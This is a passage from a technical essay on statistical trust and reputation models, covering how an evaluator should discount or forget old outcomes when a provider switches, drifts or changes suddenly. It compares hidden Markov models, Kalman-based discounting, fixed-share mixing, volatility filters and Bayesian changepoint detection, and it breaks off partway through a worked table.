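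The switch step also limits how much old successes can add to the belief. During a long run of good outcomes, the belief levels off at about 0.985, whether there have been twenty successes or five thousand. Three failures in a row then lower it to 0.65, 0.18 and 0.03. Under trust in history, an evaluator that had seen fifty good batches needed sixteen bad ones to change its judgment.

The designer has replaced λ with a switch chance and two success rates, so it matters how much a wrong value affects the evaluator's belief. If the evaluator assumes a switch chance of 1% instead of 5%, the three failures lower its belief that the provider is reliable to 0.93, 0.58 and 0.15. With 20%, they lower it to 0.33, 0.08 and 0.04. By the third failure, all three evaluators believe the provider is probably unreliable, but the one that assumes 1% needs one more failure to reach that conclusion than the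 one that assumes 5%.

The same method works for any number of states. *Learning to Trust* (2025), a paper on agents that take advice from suggesters of varying reliability, gives the general formula as background. For each new state, the agent adds up the probability of reaching it from each old state, weighted by its old belief in that old state, then multiplies the sum by the probability that the new state would produce the observation. With n states, this takes about n² multiplications per observation.

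### When outcomes arrive at uneven intervals

Separating the two steps lets the evaluator handle time and evidence separately. If providers change with the calendar, it applies the switch step once per unit of elapsed time and the weighing step once per outcome. For the provider above, k switch steps in a row give

b′ = ½ + (b − ½)(1 − 2h)ᵏ

and the belief slides back towards ½. With a switch chance of 5% per day, a belief of 0.04 rises to 0.34 after ten days without contact and to 0.44 after twenty. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.51, and the provider may deserve another trial. This is the redemption that Buchegger and Le Boudec wanted for excluded devices, and that they could not get by shrinking both counts equally. If the two switch chances differ, the belief returns to the share of time that the provider spends in the reliable state.

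*A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) applies this scheme to sports players whose matches fall at irregular times. The method stores each player's rating from their last match and accounts for the elapsed time only when they next play. Computation therefore grows with the number of players plus the number of matches, not with their product. The method also treats beliefs about different players as independent, which is an approximation in sport because each result depends on two players. This treatment is exact for providers that change independently and whose outcomes depend on nobody else.

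Providers may instead change with use. An evaluator that sees only its own dealings then misses the switches that happen while the provider serves others. ElSalamouny (2011), in *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, works out what such an evaluator observes. Let A be the table of switch chances per interaction, p the probability that this evaluator is the partner in any given interaction, and I the identity matrix. From the evaluator's side the provider is still a hidden Markov model with the same success rates, but its switch chances become

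A′ = pA(I − (1 − p)A)⁻¹

If the evaluator takes part in one in ten of the provider's interactions, a 5% chance of the provider switching behaviour per interaction becomes a 26% chance between one of the evaluator's outcomes and the next. The same provider can therefore look steady to a heavy user and erratic to an occasional one. This assumes that the provider treats all partners alike.

### Learning the switch and success rates

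The evaluator seldom knows these rates in advance, and it can't recover them from the overall share of good outcomes, because many combinations of states produce the same share. It can estimate them from how outcomes cluster. A provider with two states has four unknowns, which are the chance of switching out of each state and the success rate in each. Runs of three outcomes give four frequencies for estimating them: how often one outcome is good, how often two neighbours are both good, how often the first and third are both good, and how often all three are good.

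The usual way to fit the model is the Baum–Welch algorithm, which starts from a guess at the switch chances and success rates. It works forwards and backwards through the record to calculate how likely the provider was to be in each state at each outcome. It then replaces each switch chance with the expected share of steps on which that switch happened, and each success rate with the share of good outcomes in that state, weighting each outcome by the probability that the provider was in that state. It repeats this cycle until the estimates stop changing. Each cycle makes the observed record at least as probable as before, but a bad first guess can lead to a poor solution.

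ElSalamouny proves that, with a long enough record, the model that makes the record most probable also has the smallest long-run prediction error among models with the same number of states. The designer still has to choose that number. States may correspond to known conditions, as in ElSalamouny's example with four states, where a machine may be secure or compromised and may have enough computing resources or too few.

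A simulation in the same thesis tested a model with too few states. The provider followed the four-state model that ElSalamouny and colleagues had used to analyse discounting, but the evaluator fitted only two states and predicted from histories of 200 outcomes. When the provider was more likely to change state than to stay in the same one, the two-state model had a lower error than discounted counts with any λ. When the provider was more likely to stay, the model did better than most values of λ, but a narrow range of values did slightly better. Finding that range would require already knowing how the provider changed. However, the evaluator had a long enough record to fit its model well, so the comparison leaves out the errors that an evaluator would make while still learning.

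Those errors can be large. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, study two-state models and identify three situations in which learning breaks down:

- The provider almost never enters one of its states.
- Its state at one outcome hardly predicts its state at the next.
- The two success rates are nearly equal.

In each case, the outcomes look like tosses of a single coin. For a fixed margin of error, halving the chance of entering the rarer state quadruples the number of outcomes the evaluator needs, in the worst case, to learn the success rates. Halving the gap between the success rates multiplies that number by 16, and multiplies the number needed to learn the chances of switching states by between 16 and 64. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

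Their theorem doesn't cover a provider that stays in each state for a long time, but a simple count gives a lower limit on how many outcomes the evaluator would need. Even if it could see every switch, it would need about 25 of them to estimate the chance of switching to within a fifth of its true value. That takes around 500 outcomes if the chance is 5% and 2,500 if it is 1%.

Few providers have such records. Liu and Datta (2012), in *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model*, had data on just over 200,000 transactions by 10,000 sellers on the Polish auction site Allegro, or about twenty per seller. They tested their models on 150 sellers with more than 100 transactions each. They fitted a model to at least the first half of each seller's record and predicted the next transaction. Missed failures and false alarms both fell as they used a larger share of the record for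 fitting.

Liu and Datta also found that models based only on outcomes perform badly when cheating is rare. One simulated seller behaved honestly for eight to twelve transactions and then cheated once. A two-state model misses many such failures because it assumes a switch is equally likely after every transaction, whereas this seller becomes more likely to cheat after each honest one. Liu and Datta added information about the transaction, including how far the item's price was from the average for its category and how many items the seller had sold. This reduced both kinds of error on the real and the simulated data. But when a simulated seller's behaviour changed permanently halfway through, neither model detected the first several failures.

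Pooling data is another remedy. ElSalamouny shows that the same switch chances apply to all evaluators who deal with a provider equally often, so they can fit one model to their combined records. An evaluator could also assume that all providers change in the same way, as Duffield and colleagues do for players in their examples, and learn one set of switch chances from all the providers' records. This removes part of the reason for replacing a common λ, but the evaluator still holds a separate belief about each provider, and each belief reacts at its own speed.

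### Gradual drift

A hotel that cuts its cleaning budget may get slightly worse every month without ever jumping between two states. Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli (2010), in *A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation*, model this kind of change. They give the provider a hidden quality y, which can be any number, and convert it to a success rate:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

After each outcome, y changes by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The conversion keeps the success rate between 0 and 1 for any value of y. With τ = 0.15, a provider's success rate of 0.80 typically changes by about 0.024 per outcome. With τ = 0, the success rate never changes, and the model reduces to plain counting with a different starting belief.

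The update has the same two steps as before, on a continuous scale. The evaluator holds a probability distribution over the quality y. It multiplies the distribution at each value of y by the probability of the latest outcome given that value, then spreads the result out by τ to allow for drift. The distribution has no simple formula, so Vogiatzis and colleagues store it as a histogram and replace the integrals with sums.

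The evaluator learns τ from the record using a version of the same forward-and-backward procedure. For each pair of neighbouring outcomes, it calculates the expected squared change in y under the current value of τ. It then sets τ² to the average of these values and repeats the cycle. In a test with 500 simulated outcomes and a true τ of 0.15, the estimate started at 1.0, reached 0.455 by the sixteenth round, and settled at 0.140 within 250 rounds.

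Three further tests compared the model with older ones. For a provider that never changed, the estimated τ was close to 0 and the ratings were almost identical to those of TRAVOS, which assumes constant behaviour. For a provider that was bad for half the record and good for the rest, TRAVOS adapted poorly, while the drift model followed the change after a period of uncertainty. For a provider whose quality rose and fell smoothly, Jøsang and Ismail's discounted counts could produce a similar curve, but only with a λ found by trial and error. Each test shows only one simulated provider, and Vogiatzis and colleagues report no average errors, so the tests demonstrate that the method works but don't measure how much it improves on the older models.

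### The discount factor that drift implies

Vogiatzis and colleagues remark that λ resembles their τ, but say that it has no interpretation in terms of probability. A simpler drift model supplies one. Let the success rate itself move by a random amount with standard deviation d at each step, and treat each outcome, coded 1 or 0, as the success rate plus noise with variance v. At a success rate of x, this variance is x(1 − x), or 0.16 at 0.80. The best linear estimate under these assumptions is the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. It updates as follows:

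new estimate = old estimate + K × (outcome − old estimate), with K = P/(P + v)

Here P is the variance of the evaluator's error just before the outcome. The outcome reduces it to (1 − K)P, and the next step of drift adds d². After enough outcomes the two effects balance, so that (1 − K)P + d² = P, and therefore KP = d². The definition of K also gives P = Kv/(1 − K). Putting the second equation into the first leaves

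K²/(1 − K) = d²/v

Discounting has the same form. Once the evidence has reached its ceiling, each new outcome changes r/(r + s) to λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × outcome, which is the Kalman update with K = 1 − λ. Hence

(1 − λ)²/λ = d²/v

With R = d²/v, the solution is

λ = 1 + R/2 − √(R + R²/4)

At a success rate of 0.80, a drift of 0.02 per step gives R = 0.0004/0.16 = 0.0025 and λ = 0.95. A drift of 0.10 gives R = 0.0625 and λ = 0.78. The last column of the table shows how far the estimate typically is from the provider's current success rate, even with the ideal λ.

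| Drift per step | λ | Evidence held (outcomes) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 81 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 21 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 8.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 0.19 |

A constant discount factor is therefore the right long-run rule for a provider that drifts at a steady, known pace relative to the noise. Discounting is also roughly right at the start. With no prior knowledge, both the Kalman filter and the discounted ratio r/(r + s) give the first outcome all the weight and the second about half when it arrives.

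For small drifts, the evaluator should keep an amount of evidence roughly equal to √v/d, the ratio of the noise to the drift. If the drift has a tenth of the variance, the evaluator should keep about √10 = 3.2 times as much evidence. The analysis of switching providers gave nearly the same ratio, since stays ten times as long justified about three times the memory.

The derivation also shows when a constant λ is wrong. One case is when there are gaps between outcomes, because k steps without an outcome add k × d² to the variance. With a drift of 0.02, λ should be 0.93 for the next outcome after a gap of ten steps and 0.77 after a gap of a hundred, and it then climbs back to 0.95.

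The best λ also depends on the provider's success rate, but the direction of the effect depends on how the size of the drift varies with that rate. If the success rate drifts by 0.02 whatever its level, λ should be 0.96 for a provider at 0.50 and 0.91 for one at 0.95, whose outcomes are less noisy. Under the model of Vogiatzis and colleagues, a success rate near 1 moves very little, and the same approximation with τ = 0.15 gives 0.93 at 0.50 and 0.97 at 0.95. Whether an evaluator should remember an excellent provider's outcomes for a shorter or a longer time than a mediocre one's therefore depends on which model is more accurate, and only data on real providers could settle that.

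### Objections to the drift model

Wang and colleagues reject the model of Vogiatzis and colleagues as unrealistic. The random walk in y is a Wiener process, which they argue would require a provider to offer the same quality on average as at the beginning. They prefer to think of quality as responding to its environment and to investment in infrastructure.

This reads too much into the assumption. A mean change of 0 is what the evaluator expects before it sees any outcomes. Once outcomes arrive, the estimate follows them, as it did in the test with a provider that changed halfway. Wang and colleagues themselves use a random walk as one of their six profiles, and justify it with the example of a hotel whose quality depends on recent investment.

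The random walk does not model trends, so an evaluator using it always lags behind a provider that is steadily improving. It also assigns almost no probability to abrupt changes. With τ = 0.15, a fall in the success rate from 0.88 to 0.12 between two outcomes would be a step of about 27 standard deviations. The evaluator will still adjust to the new level, but slowly, and if it learns τ from a record with such a break, the higher τ will make its ratings noisier during steady periods. Methods that look for a sudden break and reset the record handle abrupt changes better.

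A third defect appears when a provider goes unobserved for a long time. If a provider has a success rate of 0.80 and nobody observes it for a thousand steps, the model gives about a 55% chance that the rate has moved above 0.95 or below 0.05. Pulling the rate back towards an average level would prevent this but would add one more setting.

A fairer objection from Wang and colleagues is that Vogiatzis and colleagues' model doesn't describe referrers who deliberately give extreme reports. The model assumes that an honest referrer reports the true quality with normally distributed noise, and that a dishonest one reports a random number. In simulations with 100 providers and 100 referrers, it performed better than TRAVOS when most reports were false. But the simulated liars had an honesty of zero, which in this model means they reported at random, so the results don't show how well it handles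 deliberately extreme reports.

The tests of the drift model included a provider whose behaviour varied in a wave and one whose behaviour drifted at random. Wang and colleagues overlook both and credit the model with tests on only constant and abruptly changing behaviour, so their complaint about testing is partly wrong.

Their last objection is that the update requires too much computation. They write that to rate a provider after 100 transactions, the evaluator would have to calculate "multiple integrals with dimension 100". That would be hopeless, since a grid of 100 points in each dimension would have 10²⁰⁰ cells. But the update never needs such an integral, because the latest belief curve already contains everything useful from earlier outcomes. As Vogiatzis and colleagues state, each outcome requires a one-dimensional integral for each point on the new curve. With a histogram of 100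 bars, that is about 10,000 multiplications per outcome and a million for the whole record, which was a trivial amount of computing even in 2010.

Later work offers alternatives to the histogram. In *A Closed-Form Filter for Binary Time Series*, Fasano, Rebaudo and colleagues (2019) prove that an exact formula exists if the model converts quality to a success rate with the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which has nearly the same shape as the one above. The formula brings back the problem that Wang and colleagues feared, because it contains an integral that gains a dimension with each outcome. For larger problems, Fasano and colleagues supply a particle filter, which represents the belief by a sample of possible qualities. Duffield and colleagues use only methods whose computation grows at most linearly with the numbers of players and matches. The option that needs the least computation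 is an approximate Kalman filter on y, which stores two numbers per provider, as discounted counting does.

Computing time is a bigger problem when the evaluator has to learn τ, because each round of the procedure goes through the whole record in both directions. For 500 outcomes, a histogram of 100 bars and 250 rounds, this takes several billion multiplications. A modern computer can do that in seconds, but an evaluator with thousands of providers would not have time to repeat it after every outcome. It could re-estimate τ occasionally and use the faster update in between, or adjust its rate of forgetting as the outcomes arrive.

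## Learning how fast to forget

An evaluator can adjust its rate of forgetting by trying several values of the discount factor λ at once. It keeps a separate record of the provider for each value, and each record yields a probability that the next outcome will be good. When the outcome arrives, the evaluator multiplies the weight of each λ by the probability its record gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its rating is the weighted average of the separate estimates. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) presents software that does this for forecasts, starting with equal weights on a grid of values.

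Suppose an agent uses Laplace's formula with two values, λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, which start with equal weights, and the provider delivers ten good outcomes. Under λ = 1, the predicted probabilities of these outcomes rise from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and eventually 10/11, and their product is 1/11, or 0.091. Under λ = 0.5, they rise from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.71 and 0.73, then level off at 0.75, and their product is 0.030. The weights now favour λ = 1 by 0.091/0.030, or about 3 to 1, and the combined estimate is 0.87 when the provider begins a run of five failures.

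| Failure | Its probability under λ = 1 | Its probability under λ = 0.5 | Weight on λ = 1 afterwards | Combined estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.154 | 0.500 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.214 | 0.625 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.267 | 0.688 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Fifth | 0.313 | 0.719 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The five failures have a joint probability of 0.00023 under λ = 1 and 0.039 under λ = 0.5, which is 169 times as high. The successes had favoured λ = 1 by 3 to 1, so the overall odds are 169/3, or about 56 to 1, in favour of λ = 0.5. After the failures, plain counting would still have given a probability of 0.65 that the next outcome is a success.

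The weights also respond correctly to an erratic but unchanging provider. If each outcome has a 50% chance of being good, 100 outcomes will typically favour λ = 1 by about 19 to 1, because the estimate from the shorter record keeps shifting with noise. Trust in history would lower λ for the same provider.

### Discounting as a flatter belief

Weighing values of λ in this way treats each one as a model of the provider. The statistician Jim Smith supplied such a model in 1979, in a family of forecasting models that includes one for counts of successes. Grunwald (1997), in *Some Properties and Generalizations of Nonnegative Bayesian Time-Series Models*, calls it the power steady model. The forecaster raises yesterday's belief curve to the power λ, rescales it, and uses the result as today's starting belief. For a record of (r, s) this gives

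[xʳ(1 − x)ˢ]^λ = x^(λr) (1 − x)^(λs)

which is the curve for the record (λr, λs). Multiplying the counts by λ is therefore the same as flattening the belief. With λ = 0.5, a record of (8, 2) becomes (4, 1). The curve still peaks at 0.80, but the peak drops from 3.3 to 2.5, and the central 95% widens from 0.48–0.94 to 0.36–0.96. As *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) explains, the best decision stays the same while the expected loss from it grows. The model doesn't specify how the success rate moves, only that the evaluator knows less about it than yesterday.

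Smith's version flattens the belief before each prediction, so it also discounts the latest outcome. In the example above, the odds would then be 8.5 to 1 for λ = 1 after the successes and 20 to 1 for λ = 0.5 after the failures. An evaluator can use either convention, but it has to use the same one for every λ.

Repeated flattening eventually produces a flat line, which is an odd belief about a provider when most providers in the market are good. *BOTS* (2025), a method for choosing training tasks for language models by their estimated success rates, moves the belief towards a chosen base curve instead. The new curve is the old one raised to the power λ times the base curve raised to the power 1 − λ, and it is still a beta distribution. An evaluator could use the average provider's record as the base, so that its belief about a provider it hasn't seen for a long time drifts back towards the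 average.

### How much to keep after a change

*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) calculates the best power for a single change in the success rate. The forecaster has a record from before the change and must predict the next 4,096 outcomes. Its loss on each outcome is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, measured in nats. One extra nat means that it gave the whole series a probability 2.7 times lower. The losses below are how much more the forecaster loses than one that knows the new rate. The third column is the best power times the length of the old record, which measures how much old evidence the forecaster keeps.

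| Change in success rate | Old outcomes | Evidence kept at the best power (outcomes) | Loss at the best power | Loss with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 50 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 67.4 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 1,000 | 90 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The best amount to keep depends on the size of the change and hardly at all on the length of the old record. Keeping a fixed share is therefore the wrong method for a single change, because it keeps twenty times as much of a record that is twenty times as long. Discarding the whole record would lose about 3.9 nats in every row, at most 2 more than the best power, while keeping all of it can lose 64 more than the best power. These losses would be less unequal if the forecaster had only a few outcomes left to predict.

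*ReSkill* (2026), which tracks whether a learned skill still helps an AI agent as the agent itself changes, also sets a number of outcomes rather than a share. For a batch of n new outcomes it uses

λ = M/(M + n)

With M = 50, λ is 0.91 for a batch of five outcomes and 0.50 for a batch of fifty. The record levels off at M + n outcomes, where n is the batch size, so batch size has little effect on the length of memory, unlike with a fixed λ per batch. The method estimates M from data.

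### Why no weight should reach zero

The multiplication that identifies the best λ also makes the evaluator slow to change λ after a long stable period, almost as if a programmer had fixed it. After 100 good outcomes in a row, λ = 1 is favored over λ = 0.5 by about 57 billion to 1. If the provider then starts failing, the rating is still 0.94 after five failures. It takes ten failures before λ = 0.5 becomes the favored value and the rating falls below 0.50.

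A small mixing step prevents this. After each outcome, the evaluator takes a share ε of all the weight and divides it equally among the k values of λ:

new weight = (1 − ε) × old weight + ε/k

With ε = 0.01, the weight on λ = 0.5 never falls below 0.005, and during the calm period it settles at about 0.02. The first failure raises the weight to 0.35 and the second raises it to 0.93. The rating is 0.81 after the first failure and 0.42 after the second. This ε also makes the rating in the calm period slightly lower, 0.985 instead of 0.990.

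Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced this step under the name fixed share, as a way to combine the forecasts of several experts when the best expert changes over time. Here the experts are the records with different values of λ. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, explain what it guarantees. Compare the evaluator with a rival that knew in advance which λ to use at every moment and changed it S times over t outcomes. Before any outcome arrives, fixed share gives that particular sequence a probability of at least

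(1/k)^(S+1) × ε^S × (1 − ε)^(t−1−S)

The evaluator's probability for the whole record is a sum over all such sequences, so it cannot be smaller than this one term. Taking logarithms gives

extra loss ≤ (S + 1) ln k + S ln(1/ε) + (t − 1 − S) ln(1/(1 − ε))

For four values of λ, 1,000 outcomes and two changes of the best λ, the best setting is ε = 2/999, which gives a bound of 18.6 nats, or 0.019 per outcome. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

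However, the bound is relative to the best available λ. After a collapse, the λ = 1 record still holds the hundred old successes, and reweighting cannot remove them. If the provider then stays at its new level, the evaluator needs intermediate values of λ, such as 0.9 and 0.99, to build up a longer record. Doubling the number of λ values adds only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to the bound for each stretch with the same best λ.

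### One record with a variable discount

A designer can keep one record instead of several by letting λ vary within it. *Dynamic Logistic Regression and Dynamic Model Averaging for Binary Classification* (McCormick, Raftery and colleagues, 2012) does this for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on several predictors. At each new outcome, the method compares no forgetting with forgetting at a constant rate c and uses whichever gave the outcome the higher probability. In a simulation with gradual drift and one sudden spike, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for ordinary regression.

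When the rule is applied to a provider's counts, flattening moves the estimate towards 0.5, so for a provider rated above 0.5 the evaluator forgets after each failure and never after a success. If the true rate is a steady 0.80 and c is 0.9, the record grows to about 50 outcomes, five times the maximum for a fixed λ of 0.9. After 50 straight successes, the rating takes about 17 failures to fall to 0.50, compared with seven for the fixed factor and 50 for plain counting. But the evaluator still forgets after one in five outcomes from a provider that hasn't changed.

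Other methods adjust λ slightly after each observation, in whichever direction would have improved the latest prediction. These methods can also respond to noise as if it were change. *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025) reports that a λ adjusted this way averaged around 0.9 even when the process generating the data was stable. Adding a penalty that pulled λ towards 0.999 made λ much less noisy, and stronger penalties gave similar results. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) keeps λ between 0.9 and 0.999 and notes that all algorithms of this kind impose such bounds.

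### Volatility as an unknown

Instead of adjusting λ, an evaluator can estimate how fast the provider is changing and derive the speed of learning from that. Psychologists use a model of this kind, the hierarchical Gaussian filter, to describe how people learn. *A computational framework for integrating Predictive processes with evidence Accumulation Models (PAM)* (2024) sets out the version for good-or-bad outcomes, which has three levels:

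- The outcome x₁ is good with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x₂)).
- The hidden quality x₂ takes a random step after each outcome, with variance e^(κx₃ + ω₂).
- The volatility x₃ also takes random steps, with a fixed variance e^(ω₃).

The lower two levels are the drift model of Vogiatzis and colleagues, except that the step size can rise and fall. Suppose κ = 1 and ω₂ = −4, and the evaluator rates a provider at 0.80. One failure lowers the rating to 0.75 if x₃ has been steady at 0, and to 0.67 if x₃ has been steady at 2. The drift-to-noise formula gives an equivalent λ of 0.95 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. The filter raises its estimate of x₃ when its squared errors are larger than predicted and lowers it when they are smaller.

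The exact calculation is demanding, so the filter uses approximate one-step updates. *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering* (2026) points out that the standard update for the volatility level can produce a negative variance, which is impossible, and proposes updates that avoid this. Good-or-bad outcomes also carry little information about volatility. In a simulated example in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (2023), a subtle jump in the success rate was much harder to detect from such outcomes alone than when occasional direct readings of the rate were added.

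*A computational hierarchy in human cortex* (2017) applies the filter to people receiving advice, who are in the same position as an evaluator with a referrer. The lowest level represents whether a piece of advice was accurate, the middle level represents the adviser's fidelity, and the top level represents how changeable the adviser's intentions are.

Glicko-2, a rating system that several online chess sites and game servers use, has a similar layer. It keeps a rating for each player, the uncertainty in that rating, and a volatility. With the usual starting volatility of 0.06, an uncertainty of 50 points grows to about 90 over 52 rating periods without play. With twice that volatility, it grows to about 158. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, includes volatility because results that don't fit a player's rating may mean that the player's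 skill has changed, so they should move the rating further than usual and make it less certain. Unlike SPORAS, Glicko-2 therefore learns faster when results have been more inconsistent.

### Whether people learn faster when outcomes are volatile

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust in this way. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct. In the stable phase, which lasted 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour was better switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers had the volatile phase first.

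The researchers estimated each person's learning rate, which is how far the person's expectation moved toward each outcome, as a share of the gap between the two. In the long run this equals 1 − λ. The learning rate was higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. A Bayesian learner that estimated volatility from the same outcomes had learning rates within one standard error of the human ones. Although it had no learning rate to fit, it explained people's choices better than a model with a separately fitted learning rate for every person and phase, by 46 nats over the whole experiment. It predicted only slightly more choices correctly, 87% against 86%.

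In later experiments, volatility did not always raise the learning rate. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments, and are disrupted by anxiety* (2025), adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment, the opposite of the study's prediction. *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* (2026) also found that volatility reduced the learning rate, in a task where people learned how much effort to put in. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity and volatility* (2025), volatility raised the rate of learning from good outcomes only when there was little noise.

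Noise may explain part of the disagreement. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, argue that a learner has to estimate noise (stochasticity) and volatility together, because either can cause surprising outcomes, but volatility calls for faster learning and noise for slower. In simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), a learner that could represent only volatility wrongly learned faster when noise increased. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, found that people adapt correctly to volatility but not to noise.

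Evaluators are partly protected from this confusion because, for single, independent outcomes, the success rate x fixes the noise at x(1 − x), leaving nothing else to estimate. They lose this protection when outcomes come in clusters. Suppose a provider's success rate is random in each batch of 50, as in the Random profile of Wang and colleagues, and the record so far is (250, 250). The full record and a flat belief both give the best estimate for the next batch, 0.50. But a batch with 40 successes is about a thousand times as probable under the flat belief as under the full record. After such a batch, the weights shift towards heavy forgetting, although the fault is that the model treats outcomes within a batch as independent.

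### The setting one level up

Every method here replaces λ with something else the designer must choose. Fixed share needs ε. The hierarchical Gaussian filter needs ω₃, the variance of the volatility's steps. Glicko-2 needs a constant that limits how fast volatility changes. The comments in gno.land's *glicko2.gno*, an implementation of Glicko-2, recommend a value between 0.3 and 1.2 and suggest testing which one predicts best, which is also the usual advice for λ. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (2017) puts a probability distribution on the forgetting factor, but that distribution has its own parameter. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (2022) stacks several layers, each of which weighs the discount factors of the layer below, but still leaves one discount factor to choose at the top.

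Moving the choice up a level is worthwhile if errors there do less damage, as they do in the example with 100 successes followed by failures. The table uses the same two values of λ as before.

| Mixing share ε | Rating after 100 successes | Failures until the rating falls below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 2 |

With ε a hundred times larger, the rating is four percentage points lower in calm periods and takes one fewer failure to fall. With a fixed discount factor, the same fall takes 7 failures at λ = 0.9 and 101 at λ = 1.

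The guarantees are more sensitive to a wrong ε. Koolen and de Rooij show that the penalty can grow in proportion to the number of outcomes. They describe two remedies. One shrinks the mixing share over time, roughly as c/i after the i-th outcome, where the designer chooses c. The other learns ε from the record by applying Bayes' rule to ε as well. The table gives the bounds for the earlier case of 1,000 outcomes, four values of λ and two changes.

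| Mixing rule | Bound on extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.002, the best value | 18.6 |
| ε = 0.0002 | 21.4 |
| ε = 0.02 | 32.1 |
| ε = 0.2 | 230 |
| Shrinking share, c = 1 | 25.9 |
| Shrinking share, c = 10 | 92.4 |
| Learned ε | 22.7 |

Setting ε too low is safer than setting it too high. Koolen and de Rooij recommend c = 1 because, in the long run, a poor choice of c adds only an amount of order ln t to the loss. But that amount is multiplied by c, and with 1,000 outcomes a c of 10 does worse than an ε ten times too high. Learning ε is better protection, since it adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln t to the loss, or 4.1 nats here and 7.6 after a million outcomes. By comparison, keeping a stale record of 1,000 outcomes added up to 64 nats after a single change. The drawback of learning ε is computation, which grows with the square of the number of outcomes in the exact version.

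Evidence from data is mixed on whether the upper setting matters. McCormick and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to c, because the method forgot less often when each act of forgetting was larger. But *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) varied the forgetting factor for the weights on competing models and found that extremely low values did well on two highly changeable datasets, though a different method still did better on three others. So the upper setting can matter when conditions change quickly.

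Errors in λ itself are sometimes harmless, too. Sarker and colleagues replayed their negotiation records with four discount factors and detected the saboteur in 86.5% of assessments with λ = 0.5, 89.8% with 0.7, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no discounting. The saboteur had the same aim in all twenty negotiations, so a learned λ would have had little to adapt to.

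## Detecting a sudden change in behaviour

Some providers change suddenly, for example when an operator replaces the software or the business changes hands. Statisticians call this a change point. Earlier outcomes no longer describe the provider, so the evaluator should keep the whole record until a change point and then discard everything from before it. A discount factor reduces the weight of old outcomes at a constant rate, so they count too little before the change point and too much after it.

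With λ = 0.9, the estimate for the provider whose rate dropped from 0.80 to 0.50 caught up within 50 outcomes but kept fluctuating during steady periods. With λ = 0.99, the estimate was steadier but was still at 0.61 after 50 outcomes. An evaluator that mixes several values of λ can shift to a shorter memory after a change, but none of the records it mixes starts exactly when the new behaviour does.

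### A probability for every possible starting point

The evaluator can't see when the current behaviour began, so Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, assign a probability to each possible starting time. Fearnhead and Liu developed the same calculation independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). The model assumes that the success rate is constant within a stable period and that the rate after a break is independent of the rate before it. In the simplest version, the probability of a break after each outcome is a constant, h.

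For each possible length of the current stable period, the evaluator stores a probability and the evidence pair for that many recent outcomes. When a new outcome arrives, it does the following:

1. It works out how probable each length made this outcome, using Laplace's formula on that length's own evidence pair.
2. It multiplies the probability of each length by that number.
3. It passes a share 1 − h of each result on to a period one outcome longer, and adds the outcome to that period's evidence pair.
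4. It moves the remaining share h to a period of length zero, which has an empty record.
5. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rating is the average of the separate estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

For a new provider, length zero starts with probability 1. If h = 0.05, then after one good outcome length one has probability 0.95 and length zero has 0.05. A second good outcome has probability 2/3 under length one and 1/2 under length zero. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the two lengths gives 0.633 and 0.025, or 0.962 and 0.038 after rescaling. After the evaluator sets aside 5% for a new break, lengths two, one and zero have probabilities of 0.91, 0.04 and 0.05.

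The table continues this calculation for ten successes followed by five failures. The remaining probability is the probability that the break came at some other point. The last column gives the result of Laplace's formula when the record is discounted by a fixed factor.

| Outcomes so far | Probability of no break | Probability of a break just after the tenth success | Rating | Rating with λ = 0.9 |
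|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| then 1 bad | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2 bad | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
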